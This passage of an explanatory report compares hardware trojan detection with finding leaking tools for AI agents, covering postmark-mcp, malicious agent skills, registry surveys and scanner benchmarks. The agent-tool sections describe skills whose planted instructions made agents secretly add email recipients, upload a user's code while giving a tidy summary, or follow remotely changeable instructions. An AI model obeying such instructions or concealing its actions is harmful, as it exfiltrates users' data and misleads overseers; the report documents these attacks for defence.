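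Another option is to compare two measurements from the same chip. *Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022) explains that this method, called self-referencing, needs no golden chip and reduces the effect of differences between chips. Differences between parts of the same chip remain, and a trojan that affects both measurements equally could still go unnoticed.

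Designers can also build monitors into the chip. Ferraiuolo, Zhang and Tehranipoor (2012), in *Experimental Analysis of a Ring Oscillator Network for Hardware Trojan Detection*, tested this on a manufactured chip using ring oscillators, loops of gates that switch on and off at a speed that depends on the power supply. A trojan that draws current disturbs the supply and changes the speed. The designer has to include the oscillators before the chip is made, so this doesn't help someone who buys a finished chip without them.

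A trojan's designer may expect these measurements. Jin and Sullivan, in *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits*, built a trojan that cuts off its own power while dormant, and showed that it could evade advanced fingerprinting. They proposed continuously monitoring the chip's power use while it is in service, and tested the method on manufactured chips with and without trojans. This monitoring can catch such a trojan only after it activates, when it may already have begun to leak.

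### Electromagnetic tests without a reference

Five studies from 2026 tried to detect trojans from electromagnetic emissions or power use, mostly in circuits for AES-128, which is AES with a 128-bit key. The studies used trojans taken or adapted from Trust-Hub, a public collection of test designs. None of the studies tested a trojan that a factory had built into a chip.

Researchers often run such tests on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange after manufacture. They can load a clean design and then an infected one onto the same chip, which makes experiments cheap but removes the differences between chips that make trojans hard to find.

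Three of the studies claim to need no golden reference. Tahghigh and Salmani (2026), in *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection*, held a probe near a chip and recorded 500 traces with an always-on trojan that leaked the key and 500 without it. They divided the traces into short windows, counted the statistical clusters needed to describe the frequencies in each window, and repeated this with longer windows. They expected the number of clusters in a clean chip to change with window length, as different stages of encryption became prominent. An always-on trojan should add a steady background that keeps the number stable.

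The results matched this prediction. The clean design needed fewer clusters as the windows got longer, while the infected one still needed about three over much of the range.

A follow-up, *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026), tested a similar key-leaking trojan and a ring oscillator that ran independently of the encryption. The number of clusters for the key-leaking trojan stayed near ten, the maximum the researchers allowed. In the first study, the count for the key-leaking trojan had also been stable, but lower than the clean design's. For the ring oscillator, the count fell gradually as the windows got longer, as it had for the clean design in the first study.

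Neither study gives an error rate or a fixed threshold for judging a single chip. The differences are visible because the researchers plotted clean and infected designs side by side, which a buyer without a clean chip can't do. The researchers also warn that the probe's position and environmental noise can affect the measurements.

The third study, Tahghigh and Salmani's *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026), dealt with trojans that have triggers. It turned each trace into an image of its frequencies over time, used a neural network to extract features, and checked whether the traces fell into two distinct groups. One group should come from normal operation and the other from times when the trojan is active, so the chip serves as its own reference.

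The method flagged all four infected designs and did not flag the clean one. Two of the trojans leaked the key. The other two switched off encryption and output the original message, which a tester would also notice by checking the output at the right moment.

These results are less impressive because the decision rule would miss a trojan that appears as rarely as Tahghigh and Salmani expect. The rule flags a chip only if at least 20% of the traces look abnormal, but they expect a triggered trojan to show up in only 2–5% of traces.

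The trojans in the experiment were active much more often. One of the key-leaking trojans switched on about halfway through 1,000 encryptions and stayed on. One that disabled encryption was active in about 11% of the encryptions (106 of 1,000), but the method classed about 21% of the traces as abnormal. At least half of those traces must have been normal. If the method had classified every trace correctly, the chip would have fallen below the 20% threshold and passed.

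### Power traces and dormant trojans

A trojan may leak the key as soon as it wakes up, so it is best to find it while it is dormant. Senevirathne and Rezaei (2026), in *PATCH-FFT*, tried to do this by converting recordings of an FPGA's power use into frequencies and training a neural network to recognise patterns in them. They tested eight trojans that leak keys:

| How the trojan leaks the key | Number of trojans | Accuracy when dormant | Accuracy when active |
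|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage current | 2 | 77.3–88.4% | 83.6–92.1% |
| Power used in switching | 3 | 95.5–100% | 97.8–100% |
| Radio signal | 3 | 82.8–89.2% | 84.3–92.4% |

Accuracy averaged 89.56% for dormant trojans and 92.31% for active ones. The easiest trojans to detect contained counters and other parts that kept switching before the trigger fired. Trojans that leak through small changes in leakage current were the hardest, since they cause only faint disturbances across many frequencies.

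These figures are for individual recordings, not chips, and guessing would be right about half the time. The researchers trained a separate network for each trojan, using labelled recordings with and without it, and tested it on other recordings from the same set. The results show that a dormant trojan can leave a recognisable pattern in a chip's power use, but not that the method would find a trojan nobody had seen before. The researchers left testing on other trojans to future work.

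The recordings also lack realistic variation between chips. Senevirathne and Rezaei write that the recordings for each trojan came from one FPGA, so they imitated manufacturing variation by distorting the test recordings. Average accuracy for dormant trojans fell to 88.7% with 5% distortion and 80.4% with 20%. The researchers haven't yet tested the method on chips manufactured with fixed circuits.

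Senevirathne, Vishwakarma and Rezaei (2026), in *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations*, tried to rely less on examples of trojans. They trained a model on clean recordings to predict the next power reading, expecting its predictions to be worse when a trojan was present. They still needed some infected recordings to decide how large an error should raise an alarm. They used the same public dataset but say it covers two boards, which is still far too few to represent normal manufacturing variation.

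To measure how sensitive the model was, Senevirathne and colleagues added random noise to clean recordings as a stand-in for a dormant trojan. Accuracy was 92.2% when the noise was 5% of peak power, but fell to 80.2% at 3% and to 55.7%, little better than chance, at 1%. They warn that trojans that change power use by less than 3% of the peak may escape detection, and that real dormant trojans may not look like random noise.

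## Does inspecting a chip's design or photographing it work better?

A dormant trojan may barely change a chip's power use, but its circuitry still has to be somewhere on the chip. An inspector can look for it in the design before anyone makes the chip, or photograph a finished chip and compare the pictures with the design.

Which works better depends on where the trojan got in. Analyzing the design can expose a trojan in a circuit block from an outside supplier, but not one that the factory adds later. Comparing photographs of the chip with the design can expose the factory's changes, but it would miss a trojan that was already in the design, because the two would match.

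### Logic that hardly ever matters

Designers describe a chip in code, and software turns that code into a netlist, which lists the gates and the wires between them. Two methods from 2013, FANCI and VeriTrust, search a design for inputs that almost never affect anything, because a trojan with a rare trigger needs such inputs.

Suppose an output wire normally carries a public bit *p*. A trojan makes it carry *k*, one bit of a secret key, whenever two trigger wires are both 1. This is the full truth table, with the output in each cell:

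| Trigger wires | *p* = 0, *k* = 0 | *p* = 0, *k* = 1 | *p* = 1, *k* = 0 | *p* = 1, *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

FANCI gives each input a control value, the fraction of cases in which flipping that input changes the output. Flipping *p* changes the output in the first three rows, which cover 12 of the 16 cases, so its control value is 0.75. Flipping *k* changes the output only in the last row, so its control value is 0.25. Each trigger wire also has a control value of 0.25.

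With 32 trigger wires instead of two, the control value of *k* falls to 1/2³², while that of *p* is almost 1. Random tests are likely to miss such a rare trigger, but its rarity makes the key's connection easier for FANCI to detect. For large circuits, FANCI estimates control values from a sample of cases because the full table would be too big. It then combines the values for each wire and flags suspicious wires. Some harmless circuits are also rarely active, so a person has to check the flagged wires.

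VeriTrust starts from the tests that designers already run to check that a chip works. Suppose these tests never set both trigger wires to 1. VeriTrust then treats the last row of the table as blank and looks for inputs that aren't needed to determine the output in the other rows. The rule "output equals *p*" is correct in all 12 remaining cases, so *k* and both trigger wires are unnecessary, and VeriTrust reports the output as suspicious.

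### How well the two methods did

In *VeriTrust*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2013) placed 33 trojans in a processor-based design and ran 17 test programs. At least four of the trojans leaked data. VeriTrust found all 33, while an earlier method, which looked for pairs of signals that stayed equal throughout the tests, found 19. The comparison favours VeriTrust somewhat, because the researchers had modified some of the trojans in ways known to defeat the earlier method.

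VeriTrust also flags harmless circuits that the tests did not exercise. Zhang and colleagues plot the number of flagged circuits but don't give a false alarm rate. That number fell as they ran more tests, but designers would still have had to examine the circuits that remained. The 17 programs took about 35% longer with VeriTrust running.

*A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods* (Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues, 2014) describes a 2013 contest in which FANCI's developers tested the tool. Teams from several continents hid backdoors in designs of their own choosing, so the developers couldn't tune FANCI to known examples. The developers had about three days and spent roughly an hour per design examining the results by hand.

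FANCI caught every rarely active backdoor, including one triggered by a 66-bit code. It caught only a few of the frequently active ones, as its developers had expected. It also ran out of time on some large designs. The contest didn't produce a false alarm rate either.

By the end of 2014, researchers had designed trojans that escaped both methods.

Waksman and colleagues recommend combining FANCI with ordinary tests, which should catch a backdoor that is often active. This works if the backdoor produces wrong outputs, but not if it constantly leaks a key through the chip's power use, because then the outputs stay correct and the circuit is never idle.

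VeriTrust has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues argue that it can't miss a trojan that adds its own trigger inputs and leaves the chip's normal functions intact, but they assume that a test will expose any trojan it triggers. If a test triggers a trojan that leaks by radio, the chip's outputs are still correct, so the test passes and VeriTrust treats the trojan's circuitry as harmless because the test has used it.

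### Following a key through the gates

Another approach is to check whether a secret can reach an output. Gate-level information flow tracking (GLIFT), which Mohit Tiwari and colleagues introduced in 2009, applies flow labels to individual bits and gates.

Take an AND gate, whose output is 1 only if both inputs are 1, and suppose that one input is public and the other secret:

| Public input | Secret input | Output | Does the secret affect the output? |
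|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

When the public input is 0, the output is 0 whatever the secret is. When the public input is 1, the output is a copy of the secret. A simple tracker would mark the output as secret in all four rows, because one of the inputs is secret. GLIFT marks it only in the last two. For inputs *a* and *b*, its rule is to mark the output if

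(*a* is marked and *b* = 1) or (*b* is marked and *a* = 1) or (both are marked).

Other kinds of gate have similar rules. Tracking at this level also catches implicit flows, which ordinary taint tracking misses. If the medical tool described earlier were a circuit, the comparison with "diabetes" would be made of gates, so the mark would pass through them to the flag for every patient.

GLIFT still raises some false alarms because it analyzes each gate separately. If a secret bit and its opposite both enter an OR gate, the output is always 1 and reveals nothing. GLIFT marks the output as secret anyway, since both inputs are secret.

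Running GLIFT during ordinary tests would miss the trojan in the first table. Unless both trigger wires are 1, an AND gate combines the key bit with a public 0, so the key's mark doesn't pass through the gate. A verifier can instead check whether any possible input would carry the mark to the output. Here it would find that setting both trigger wires to 1 does. If it establishes that no such input exists, it has proved that the key can't reach that output.

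In 2012 Eric Love, Yier Jin and Yiorgos Makris proposed that suppliers of circuit blocks deliver their designs with proofs of agreed security properties. The buyer's computer can then check the proofs, which is much easier than finding them. But Zhang and colleagues note that formal verification usually doesn't scale to large circuits.

An encryption chip needs an exception for its encrypted output. A trojan could then hide key bits there, and the proof would still hold.

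These proofs also cover only the values on wires, not power use or radio emissions. A proof that the key never reaches an output could therefore be correct for a chip that contains the MOLES trojan, which leaks through power use. A proof about the design also doesn't cover anything the factory changes afterwards.

### Comparing photographs with the design

To find changes made at the factory, an inspector has to look at the chip itself. Its logic consists of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits, such as AND gates, that each do a simple job. Filler cells, which do no computing, occupy the gaps. A factory could put a logic cell where the design has filler, or replace one logic cell with another.

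Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested whether electron microscope images would reveal such changes. They used four chips from successive manufacturing generations, with feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023), the researchers couldn't alter finished chips, so one of them made small changes to the design files instead. The others had to find where the files and chips differed, without knowing what had been changed.

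The researchers ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip to expose the lowest layer, where the cells are. They took thousands of images, stitched them together and lined them up with the design file. Software then examined each cell. To find added cells, it looked for electrical contacts, which appear as bright spots, in places where the design showed only filler. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell with another on the same chip that was supposed to be the same type, so the researchers didn't need a reference chip known to be unmodified.

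Each chip had ten changes, four added cells and six replaced ones:

| Chip | Total cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

The method found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, a rate of about 0.015%. Only about one in 15 of the 554 flagged cells had changed, but a person could check them all in about nine hours at a minute each.

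All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip, which also had most of the false alarms. Small features are harder to photograph clearly, and Ruhr University Bochum notes that a single hair or speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells on a chip like this. Puschner and colleagues thought better microscopes and software would probably help.

These results are much stronger than those from the power and delay measurements, and the inspector doesn't need to set off the trojan or know what it does. However, the researchers placed the changes at random, whereas an attacker could choose replacements that are especially hard to see.

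### Cells that look alike

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) used the same images to test whether the misses were due to poor pictures or to the cells themselves. For each cell type, they combined 50 images to remove noise and recorded where the contacts were. They then compared every pair of cell types with the same width but different functions.

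The similarity score for a pair of cells is the share of their contacts that line up. If two cells have 16 contacts between them and 12 line up, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means the patterns are identical.

Average scores were between 0.35 and 0.37 on the three older chips and 0.5 on the 28-nanometre chip. Five pairs of cells on the 28-nanometre chip scored 1, as did one pair each on the 40- and 90-nanometre chips. The closest pair on the 65-nanometre chip scored 0.97. So the newest chip was harder to inspect partly because its cells look more alike. Clearer images of the same kind can't fix this, because a method that compares contacts can't distinguish cells with identical contact patterns.

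Dorschel and colleagues also improved the detection method. The 2023 software flagged a cell if it looked too different from its supposed type, whereas the new software flags it if another type fits clearly better, so a stray bright spot is less likely to cause a false alarm. The new software found all 24 of the replaced cells in the original experiment, including the three that the earlier software had missed. The replacements were random, and none of them swapped a cell for a type that the new software couldn't tell apart from the original.

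The new software reduced false alarms for replaced cells from 343 to 91 on the 28-nanometre chip, and from 136 to 30 on the 90-nanometre chip. False alarms rose from 11 to 16 on the 40-nanometre chip. They rose from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65-nanometre chip because the software mistook bright flaws in the images for contacts. Dorschel and colleagues suggest using the two methods together, since they fail for different reasons.

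Designers can deal with the look-alike cells by leaving them out of the design, since they choose from hundreds of cell types and can usually build the same logic in several ways. Dorschel and colleagues excluded the nine types that made up the five identical pairs from a 28-nanometre processor design. Area, speed and power each worsened by less than 0.05%. The factory could still use the excluded cells in a trojan, but an inspector could spot them because they would no longer look like anything in the design.

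A designer has to do this analysis only once for each cell library. Dorschel and colleagues also ask the companies that create the libraries to give each cell type a different pattern of contacts.

Their study covers only attackers who replace one standard cell with another from the same library. A malicious factory could also change the doping, the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves, without altering the visible layout. Some microscope techniques can reveal doping, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that using them on a whole chip would be expensive and difficult.

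### What a full inspection requires

Imaging requires a golden design file instead of a golden chip. Puschner and colleagues assumed that the design was clean and that any tampering happened at the factory or in transport. A buyer who doesn't trust the design's suppliers therefore has to analyse the design first, subject to all the limits of FANCI, VeriTrust and formal proofs. The file also needs protection on its way to the factory. Dorschel and colleagues point out that someone who intercepts it, or a single employee with access, could replace cells without the rest of the factory knowing.

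The inspection also destroys the chip. Some X-ray methods can image a chip without destroying it, but at high resolution they have so far needed a particle accelerator. Infrared imaging is gentler but shows less detail. In practice, the buyer inspects a few samples and assumes the rest match.

That assumption is reasonable if the attacker altered the design file or the masks, because every chip made from them will have the same change, so one sample is enough. It is weaker if the factory altered only some chips. Suppose 1% of the chips contain a trojan. A random sample of ten has less than a 10% chance of including one, and the buyer would have to destroy 299 chips to have a 95% chance of finding one. Photographing the 28-nanometre chip took about 36 hours, so photographing 299 like it would take one microscope well over a year.

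## What leaking tools have been found among those built for AI agents?

Researchers have found tools for AI agents that leaked data for days or weeks while working normally. This happened even though an overseer can often read a tool's code line by line, which is much easier than photographing a chip. In nearly all known cases, the tools made undeclared transmissions over ordinary connections.

### postmark-mcp

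Postmark is a service that companies use to send emails such as receipts and password resets. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, was developing an MCP server on GitHub to let agents send emails through it. In September 2025 a developer with no connection to the company copied the code and published it as postmark-mcp on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Postmark says it had not yet published its own server there, so anyone searching npm for the official name would have found the copy.

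The first fifteen versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line, which put the developer's address in the blind copy (BCC) field of every email. The agent had no sign of this because it only wrote a request to send an email, and the server added the address afterwards. The emails still arrived, and the hidden copies went out through the same mail service, so neither a functional test nor a list of the tool's connections would have exposed the leak. The copies appeared in the email logs, which Postmark told affected users to check.

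Accounts differ on how long the package was clean before it began leaking. Koi, the security company that discovered the leak, warned that a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it turns malicious, and put downloads at 1,500 a week. But The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released version 1.0.16 on 17 September, and iTnews' *First malicious MCP server for AI found* gives the same dates. The clean versions therefore had about two days to build trust.

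The developer had deleted the package by the time Koi published its findings on 25 September, so the malicious version was available for about eight days at most. The vulnerability database OSV listed the package on 26 September, and its entry, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), confirms that version 1.0.16 was the first malicious one.

The Hacker News counts 1,643 total downloads, so Koi's weekly figure accounts for most of the package's downloads. Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day went to the developer. It assumed that a fifth of the weekly downloads were in active use, each by a different organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi acknowledged that this was a guess. Some people may have downloaded only a clean version, and one organisation can download a package many times.

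Koi's monitoring software flagged a change in the package's behaviour in version 1.0.16, and Koi's researchers then read the code and found the new line. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) notes that the developer had not disguised it. When Koi asked for an explanation, the developer deleted the package without replying. That stopped new downloads, but copies already installed would keep leaking until someone removed them.

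### Leaks written as instructions

A skill can cause the same leak without any malicious code. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an email skill whose instructions told the agent to add a hidden recipient and not to tell the user. This leak is easier to see than the one in postmark-mcp because the agent has to write the extra address into its own request. Anyone who checked an approval prompt or a log of tool calls would see it.

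The security company Mitiga tested a more ambitious leak in early 2026. Its *007* describes a skill that helped an agent write software tests but also contained instructions to upload the user's code. The researchers loaded the skill into the coding assistant Cursor, which wrote good tests, copied the entire project to an outside public repository and gave the user a tidy summary of its work. The user had to respond only four times. The file skill-audit.log was still empty after two runs.

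*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mitiga published this skill in a public registry and inflated its download count. Mitiga's account describes this only as something an attacker might do. The demonstration therefore shows that an agent would carry out the leak, but not that the skill would have stayed in a registry or that strangers would have installed it.

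Mitiga doesn't explain what the empty log was supposed to record, so the skill may have avoided the log, or the log may never have covered uploads. The upload did appear on GitHub as a new branch and an open pull request under the agent's name. Li and colleagues argue that recording an agent's actions isn't enough when the agent has done what its instructions asked. An overseer also needs to know which files the skill should read and where it may send them.

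### A leak in one line of configuration

In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) report finding a stock-analysis skill that sent every query through an attacker's server. The skill fetched market data and produced a report, as advertised, but one line in its configuration set the attacker's server as its proxy, which relays traffic between the user and other services.

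Unless the requests had their own encryption, whoever ran the proxy could see which shares the user asked about and any portfolio identifiers or login tokens in the requests, and could change the answers. With encryption, the operator would normally see which services the user contacted but not what the requests contained.

Code analysis struggles to detect this leak because the skill doesn't need to read private files or run suspicious commands. Tracing data through the code is also inconclusive, since a stock query is supposed to go out over the network and many companies use proxies for legitimate reasons. Whether the skill leaks information depends on who runs the server it contacts, which can't be determined from the code. Monitoring the skill's connections would have a better chance of detecting the leak, because the traffic would go to an unfamiliar server instead of a known source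 of market data.

Other attackers have redirected the agent's connection to its language model. Liu and colleagues found a skill that did this, exposing every prompt and document the agent sent to the model. Mitiga's *AI Agent Supply-Chain Malware in Instruction Files* (2026) reports settings that sent traffic for Anthropic's Claude models through attackers' servers.

### Searching the registries

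Three surveys from 2026 looked for malicious skills in public registries:

| Survey | Skills examined | Candidates | Confirmed malicious | What the confirmed skills did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 4,287 | 157 (0.16%) | 90 of 157 used techniques for sending data out |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 534 | 76 (1.9%) | No overall share given for data theft |
| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 | 359 | 131 (0.10%) | 35 of the 82 disguised skills stole credentials |

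Liu and colleagues collected skills from two registries in January. They searched the instructions and scripts for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that gathers passwords, and used a language model to look for manipulative instructions. They then ran the 4,287 candidates in a sandbox containing fake passwords and keys, and recorded each skill's network traffic and file use. In the sandbox, 762 skills did something suspicious. Two researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious, all of which the registries later removed.

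One publisher produced 85 of the 157, each imitating a different brand. The publisher assured users that these skills never transmitted their credentials. Another confirmed skill was a copy of a legitimate one for PowerPoint files, with three lines added to the original 484. The new lines were instructions to run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files to an outside server.

Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues scanned the ClawHub registry on behalf of the security company Snyk and reported the results in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (dated February 2026, preprint May 2026). Their software found at least one critical problem in each of 534 skills. They confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand but didn't have time to review everything the software flagged. All 76 contained malicious code, and 91% also used instructions to manipulate the agent.

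The rates in the table are not directly comparable. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues scanned ClawHub when attackers were flooding it with malicious skills. Koi had just found 341 there, and Li and colleagues report that the count later reached at least 1,184. Etteib and colleagues examined a much larger ClawHub collection for their June survey and confirmed 48 malicious skills among 30,228, or 0.16%. Removals and the registry's growth may explain part of the drop, but the two teams also used different methods.

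None of the surveys reports how many malicious skills did their advertised job, but some clearly did. VirusTotal (2026) describes a skill that displayed a weather report while trying to give its author remote access to the computer. Li and colleagues cite Cisco's finding that the most popular community skill on one large marketplace stole credentials while performing its advertised task.

### The attention-based detector

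Etteib and colleagues wanted a more efficient way to search a whole registry. When a language model reads a text, it calculates attention weights, numbers that determine how much each part of the text affects what the model writes next. The researchers reasoned that a malicious instruction must receive high attention weights to work, even if it sits among many legitimate instructions.

The detector first has a small model read the whole skill and adds up the attention each passage receives. A larger model then judges whether any of the five passages with the highest totals is malicious. The larger model cost an estimated $34 for all 134,934 skills, compared with about $76 if it had read every skill in full.

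In a laboratory test with 21 malicious skills, the planted instruction was among the top five passages in 18 cases. However, the larger model flagged only 11 of the 21 as malicious. It flagged none of the 120 harmless skills.

For the registry survey, two researchers reviewed 359 skills that had been flagged by the detector or by the larger model reading the full text. They confirmed 131 as malicious and classed 80 as security tools that could be used for attacks. Another 27 were false alarms, and the remaining 121 remained disputed. The detector's precision was 83% on the skills that the reviewers agreed were either malicious or harmless, but they confirmed only about 36% of the 359 skills as malicious.

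Of the 131 malicious skills, 49 were barely disguised and 82 were made to look useful. The detector caught 68 of the 82, while the larger model caught only 37 when it read the full text. Etteib and colleagues think that pages of harmless documentation diluted the warning signs. The detector did worse on short commands inside longer passages, which accounted for 13 of the 22 malicious skills that only the full reading caught.

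These figures probably overstate how many disguised skills the detector finds, since a skill that both methods missed would never have reached the reviewers.

### How the leaks came to light

| Case | What exposed it | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | An alert about a new version, then code review | About 8 days |
| PowerPoint copy | Text patterns and a sandbox, then manual review | Not reported |
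| Stock-analysis skill | Language models reading the text, then manual review | Not reported |
| Paperclip copies | Running the skills in a contained environment | About 22 days |

The last case involved copies of skills for Paperclip, a popular AI tool. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, the copies were clean when they appeared on the skills.sh registry in early July 2026. On 11 July their publisher added malicious set-up instructions, which led agents to run a program that stole passwords and access keys. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks, so a reviewer who read only those would have missed the change.

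The skills were trending on skills.sh throughout July, and their install counters reached a combined 1.7 million. That total covers several related skills and can count the same user more than once, so it isn't the number of victims.

Zenity Labs found the campaign late on 1 August, partly by luck, when its researchers decided to check another large batch of skills for malware while preparing a conference talk. The same publisher had put two malicious packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software, where other investigators spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. This faster detection suggests that skill registries received much less effective scrutiny than PyPI. The platforms removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity Labs' report.

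Comparing postmark-mcp and the PowerPoint copy with their originals could have exposed both quickly, because each differed from its original by only a few lines. The original serves as a golden reference, which buyers of chips often lack. But the overseer has to know that an original exists, and many tools have none.

None of these accounts reports that a user noticed the leak. An agent did help in the ClawHub case, where the bot that the skills were targeting found them, according to Koi's headline. But it did so during a security audit, not by becoming suspicious of a tool while using it for something else.

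### What the surveys cannot count

The number of malicious skills is probably higher than the surveys report, because a skill can behave well throughout a test. Liu and colleagues ran each candidate for up to 60 seconds at a time. They later reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed as malicious, and 93% of those contained triggers that had not fired during the tests. They don't say how many of these would have caused harm, so we can't simply add them to the 157 confirmed skills.

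Searches also miss leaks that differ from those researchers expect. Liu and colleagues never ran the 94,093 skills that matched none of their patterns. The detector used by Etteib and colleagues focuses on instructions and doesn't target malicious code in separate script files.

A skill can also change its behaviour after a survey has checked it. Li and colleagues describe a June 2026 test in which researchers at Air Security published a skill that told agents to consult an outside web page. Every scanner applied to the skill passed it. The researchers then changed the page and gained control of more than 26,000 agents, although the skill's files had never contained anything malicious. The same team found that 17,822 of 142,836 published skills relied on outside instructions that someone could change in this way.

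The surveys cover only some of the tools agents use. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* says that skills.sh alone now lists more than a million skills. The surveys also leave out private skills and remote MCP servers, whose operators can copy data in ways that a search of skill files would not reveal.

### Has anyone found a covert channel?

There seems to be no public report of an agent tool that used a true covert channel in the wild. Li and colleagues examined seven documented incidents and demonstrations involving skills, and none used one. The stolen data left through emails, web requests, proxies and uploads to code repositories.

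The closest candidates are two skills on ClawHub. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that these skills inserted "unicode contraband" into every message the agent sent. Unicode, the standard set of codes for text, includes characters that readers can't see, which could in principle carry a hidden message. But they don't say that these characters carried the user's data or that anyone was collecting it, and they describe the first skill as taking no malicious action in itself.

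The lack of known covert channels is weak evidence that none exist, because the surveys looked mainly for suspicious text, code and connections. A tool that leaked information through the timing of ordinary requests might have passed all their checks. But attackers have had little reason to use such methods, since secretly copying every email worked until someone read the code.

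## How well do scanners catch tools that do their job and leak?

People found most of the leaks described above by reading a tool's code or instructions. Nobody can do that for a registry of a million skills, so registries use scanners, programs that look for signs of malice. According to *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), skills.sh displays reports from three scanners, and ClawHub combines the results of three when it reviews a skill.

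A scanner's false negative rate is the share of malicious tools it misses, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless tools it flags. Judging a scanner requires both rates, because a scanner that flags every tool catches all the malicious ones but also flags all the harmless ones.

### Four ways to scan a tool

Signature matching compares a file with known malware. VirusTotal, a Google service, runs each file through many antivirus scanners. It rarely flags harmless software, but a newly written leak has no signature to match.

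Code-pattern rules, used by Bandit and Semgrep, search source code for suspicious operations, such as running text as a command. These rules can catch code nobody has seen before, but many harmless tools also run commands and contact servers.

Other scanners use a language model to review the tool's code and description. The model may flag an email tool that contacts a second server when it has no reason to. Cisco, Tencent and Ant Group have all released such scanners for MCP servers.

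A sandboxed run, like those in Liu and colleagues' registry survey, records what the tool does, so the scanner doesn't need to understand the source code. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) compared sandboxed runs with source analysis on nine servers with deliberate security flaws. Source analysis flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript servers, while sandboxed runs flagged all nine. The servers were vulnerable but weren't leaking information. None were harmless, so the comparison didn't measure how often sandboxed runs raise false alarms.

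A sandbox also has to get the tool to do its job. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) found that many real MCP tools need particular inputs, login details or files before they read any sensitive data. An automatic test that doesn't supply these may never run the code that leaks.

### The MalTool test

*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested six scanners on 5,727 real tools with malicious code added and 4,846 harmless ones. It also tested a combination that flagged a tool if any of the six did. The malicious code did 13 kinds of harm. In 441 of the tools, it sent the tool's inputs to a remote server, and in another 441 it sent files from the user's machine.

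The researchers ran 130 of the modified tools by hand, and all of them still did their advertised job. One was an email tool that delivered each message and also sent its contents elsewhere.

| Scanner | Missed: inputs sent to a server | Missed: files sent to a server | Harmless repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Bandit | 17% | 13% | 63% |
| Semgrep | 63% | 60% | 17% |
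| Tencent | 47% | 49% | 38% |
| Cisco | 14% | 20% | 0.6% |
| Ant Group | 66% | 36% | 36% |
| All six combined | 9% | 8% | 66% |

The last column combines the study's figures for eleven categories of tool. A repository is a project's collection of code and can contain several tools.

VirusTotal missed all 100 tools that send out their input, even though one antivirus scanner's alarm was enough to count as a detection. The combination missed the fewest leaks but flagged about two-thirds of the harmless repositories. Two of the researchers examined 200 of the supposedly harmless tools it flagged and found no explicit malicious behaviour in any.

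A high false positive rate also makes a scanner look better at finding leaks than it is. Hu and colleagues tested the malicious code both by itself and inside real tools. Bandit missed 50% of the input-sending leaks by themselves but only 17% inside real tools. Bandit flags most real projects anyway, so many of its correct alarms may have had nothing to do with the leak. Cisco's scanner missed 5% of these leaks by themselves and 14% inside real tools, as we would expect if it was reacting to the leak itself and the surrounding code made the leak harder to find.

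Cisco's scanner did much worse on some other kinds of harm. For example, it missed 90% of the modified tools that searched for saved credentials.

### What an alarm is worth

How often an alarm is right depends on how common leaking tools are. If a share *p* of tools leak, and a scanner flags a share *d* of the leaking tools and a share *f* of the harmless ones, the share of its alarms that are right is

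*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose that 1 tool in 100 leaks, and that a registry scans 10,000 tools for leaks of the input-sending kind:

| | All six combined | Cisco |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking tools flagged, out of 100 | 91 | 86 |
| Harmless tools flagged, out of 9,900 | About 6,500 | About 60 |
| Alarms that are right | About 1 in 70 | About 6 in 10 |
| Tools that pass but leak | About 1 in 370 | About 1 in 720 |

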